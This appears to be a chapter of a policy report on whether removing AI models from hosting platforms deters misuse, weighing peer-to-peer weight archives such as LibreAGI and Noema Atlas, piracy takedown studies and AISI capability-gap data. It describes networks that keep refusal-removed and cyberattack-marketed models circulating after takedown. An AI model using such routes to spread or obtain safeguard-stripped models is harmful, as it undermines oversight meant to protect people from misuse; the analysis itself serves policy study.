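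According to AI-Radar, the developers of Noema Atlas, a peer-to-peer network for model weights, wanted to prepare for a national authority restricting some models, such as Chinese ones, and the shutdown of Claude Fable had alarmed users. Peer-to-peer sharing could not have kept Fable available, because Anthropic had never published its weights. But users can put a public model back into circulation after Hugging Face has removed it. Noema Atlas identifies each file by its hash, so they can trust a stranger's copy as much as the original.

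Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face gave people another reason to look for alternatives. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced the $12.93 billion deal on 3 September. He promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. But Nvidia needs export licences from the US government, so some users may still doubt that it would resist official pressure as firmly as an independent company would. Hippius used the deal to advertise its own distributed registry in *Hugging Face Alternatives*.

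LibreAGI, a members-only torrent site, rewards members for helping to keep rare models available. Members earn credit based on the size of the models they seed and how long they seed them, with four times the usual rate for a model that has only one remaining copy. This should counter the tendency for everyone to share the same popular files. The site also publishes a catalogue with enough information for someone else to rebuild the network if LibreAGI closes.

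So far, the archive is small. In *LibreAGI* (2026), written for the Korean PyTorch users' forum, 박정환 counted 33 entries in its catalogue at the end of November, 23 of them models that no longer refuse requests. The largest was 84.5 GB. Together they took up about 936 GB, which is less than Kimi K3 alone and would fit on a 1-terabyte drive. All 30 of the Hugging Face repositories they came from were still online, so the archive had not yet needed to replace any of them. 박정환 could not check how many members were seeding.

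These projects also depend on Hugging Face. Pirate Face describes its models as impossible to take down, but its torrents fetch some data directly from Hugging Face, and users can only submit models that are already there. If Hugging Face deleted DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the site's one seeder would have to supply the whole file. At 20 megabits per second, uploading one complete copy would take three and a half days, though simultaneous downloaders could share pieces with each other. LibreAGI also checks every upload against a public Hugging Face repository, so members have to save a model before it is removed. Both sites favour models with permissive licences, and a copyright notice against such a model would usually have little basis.

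### Whether removal stops casual users

The International AI Safety Report, which experts write for governments, claims that removing a model from hosting platforms is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. This is true only if these users depend on a few platforms and many of them give up when a model is removed.

There is good evidence that people depend on a few platforms. 10a Labs searched GitHub for software that uses models without safeguards and found 1,643 applications. The instructions for 43% of them mention Ollama, compared with 14% that mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The Dolphin family of models appears in 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama's registry includes it and users can install it with a single command.

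New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise sped up in mid-2025, as Ollama's registry matured, several months before the number of new models jumped. This suggests that developers respond more to convenience than to the number of models on offer, although the models were also improving over the same period, which may have attracted developers.

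Ordinary open-weight models show a similar pattern. Longpre and colleagues found that three organisations that repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Many people then run the files with llama.cpp, a free program that both Ollama and LM Studio use. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) describes how Hugging Face became closely tied to this program. Contributors added features that convert Hugging Face models and download them directly, and in February 2026 the program's founding team joined the company. If Hugging Face removed a model, the usual command for downloading it would fail on many computers.

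It is less certain that people would give up at that point. The developers in 10a Labs' data can change a model's source by editing a line or two. The researchers classified 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. Someone who can only pick a model from a list is more likely to be stuck, but could also pick the next one. The data cover which sources people used while the models were available, but not what they did after losing one.

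### Evidence from film and music piracy

Researchers have studied the effects of removal more carefully for pirated films and music, where courts and police have closed or blocked many sites, and their results are mixed.

US authorities closed Megaupload, one of the largest file-sharing sites, in January 2012. In *Gone in 60 Seconds* (2014), Brett Danaher and Michael Smith compared digital film sales in 12 countries with different levels of Megaupload use. Sales rose more where more people had used the site, and Danaher and Smith estimated that the closure raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5% to 8.5%. Even so, most of the site's users did not become paying customers.

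The police closure of the German streaming site kino.to in June 2011 had a larger immediate effect, but it soon faded. Luis Aguiar, Jörg Claussen and Christian Peukert tracked the site's users through their browsing records in *Catch Me If You Can* (2018). The users' piracy fell by about 30% in the first four weeks, while their use of licensed sites rose by only 2.5%. Piracy then recovered as new sites took over. The audience was spread over more sites than before, which would have made another closure less effective.

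British courts blocked piracy sites in several waves. Danaher, Smith and two colleagues found in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020) that blocking only The Pirate Bay, in 2012, did not increase the use of legal services. People went to other piracy sites or got round the block. When the courts blocked 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014, affected users increased their use of paid streaming services by very roughly a tenth.

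For music, the closest comparison is a 2009 Swedish law that made it easier to identify people who shared files illegally. Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang estimated in *Piracy and Music Sales* (2014) that the law reduced internet traffic by 16% and increased music sales, but that most of the effect disappeared within about six months. The law threatened users with legal action and did not close any sites, so its effects are weaker evidence about removal.

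The British result is probably the most relevant to AI models. Removing a model only from Hugging Face is like removing a film only from The Pirate Bay, because people can easily find other hosts, such as Ollama's registry and ModelScope. Removing it from most of the large platforms within a short time should deter more people, though the German result suggests that this effect would shrink as people learned of new sources.

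Removal may work better for models than for films in some ways and worse in others. A film fan returns for something new every week and so has many chances to learn about a replacement site, while most people who look for a particular model may try only once. But one download of a model is enough for years of use, so removal affects only people who don't have it yet. The effect is also harder to measure for models. Piracy researchers could measure sales of a legal alternative, but nobody records how many would-be fraudsters gave up. The film industry helped fund the research centre behind the Megaupload and British studies, so their estimates call for some caution.

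This evidence supports a weaker version of the Safety Report's claim. Removal probably deters a noticeable share of casual users for a while, particularly if several platforms act together, but the piracy studies give no reason to expect that it deters most of them for long.

### How soon an equivalent model appears

Someone who can't find a removed model may not need it if another does the same job. The time until an equivalent appears limits the benefit of even a perfect removal:

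months of new use prevented = share of would-be users turned away × months until an equivalent is available

If removal turned away 30% of would-be users and an equivalent model appeared after five months, the removal would prevent one and a half months' worth of new use. Removing every copy on the first day would prevent five months' worth.

AISI has measured this delay for cyberattacks. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every difficulty level as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated 32-step attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

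These figures are only a rough forecast. The seven-month figure is less certain than the four-month one because AISI relied on fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, so they may be slightly closer to the frontier than the results suggest. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI warns that its results don't show whether open-weight models will match those jumps as quickly.

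The gaps are similar or shorter on general tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Hugging Face's autumn report puts the gap at two to five months on some benchmarks, according to a summary by 凤凰网.

If the weights of a leading closed model leak, the time gained by removing them depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If every public host removed the leaked files, people could still expect an open-weight model of similar ability within about half a year. The developer and the government could use that time to fix the software flaws that the model could exploit, which could make the delay valuable.

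If the removed model was already open-weight, users may find a substitute the same day. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each solved 69% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, 凤凰网 reports, so removing one would leave programmers with an equally good alternative. Modified versions can also be replaced. Stokel-Walker found that similar versions of GLM-5.3 stayed online after Hugging Face removed the one marketed for cyberattacks. To deprive people of an ability, a host would have to remove every model that has it, including many that people use for lawful work.

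Substitution matters less when the harm comes from a specific file. The LoRAs of real people that Civitai banned each reproduce one person's likeness, and a better general image model does not supply the likeness of a private individual. Someone could make a new LoRA, but that takes more effort than downloading one. A removal can therefore help a victim for much longer than five months, if the host also catches re-uploads of the file.
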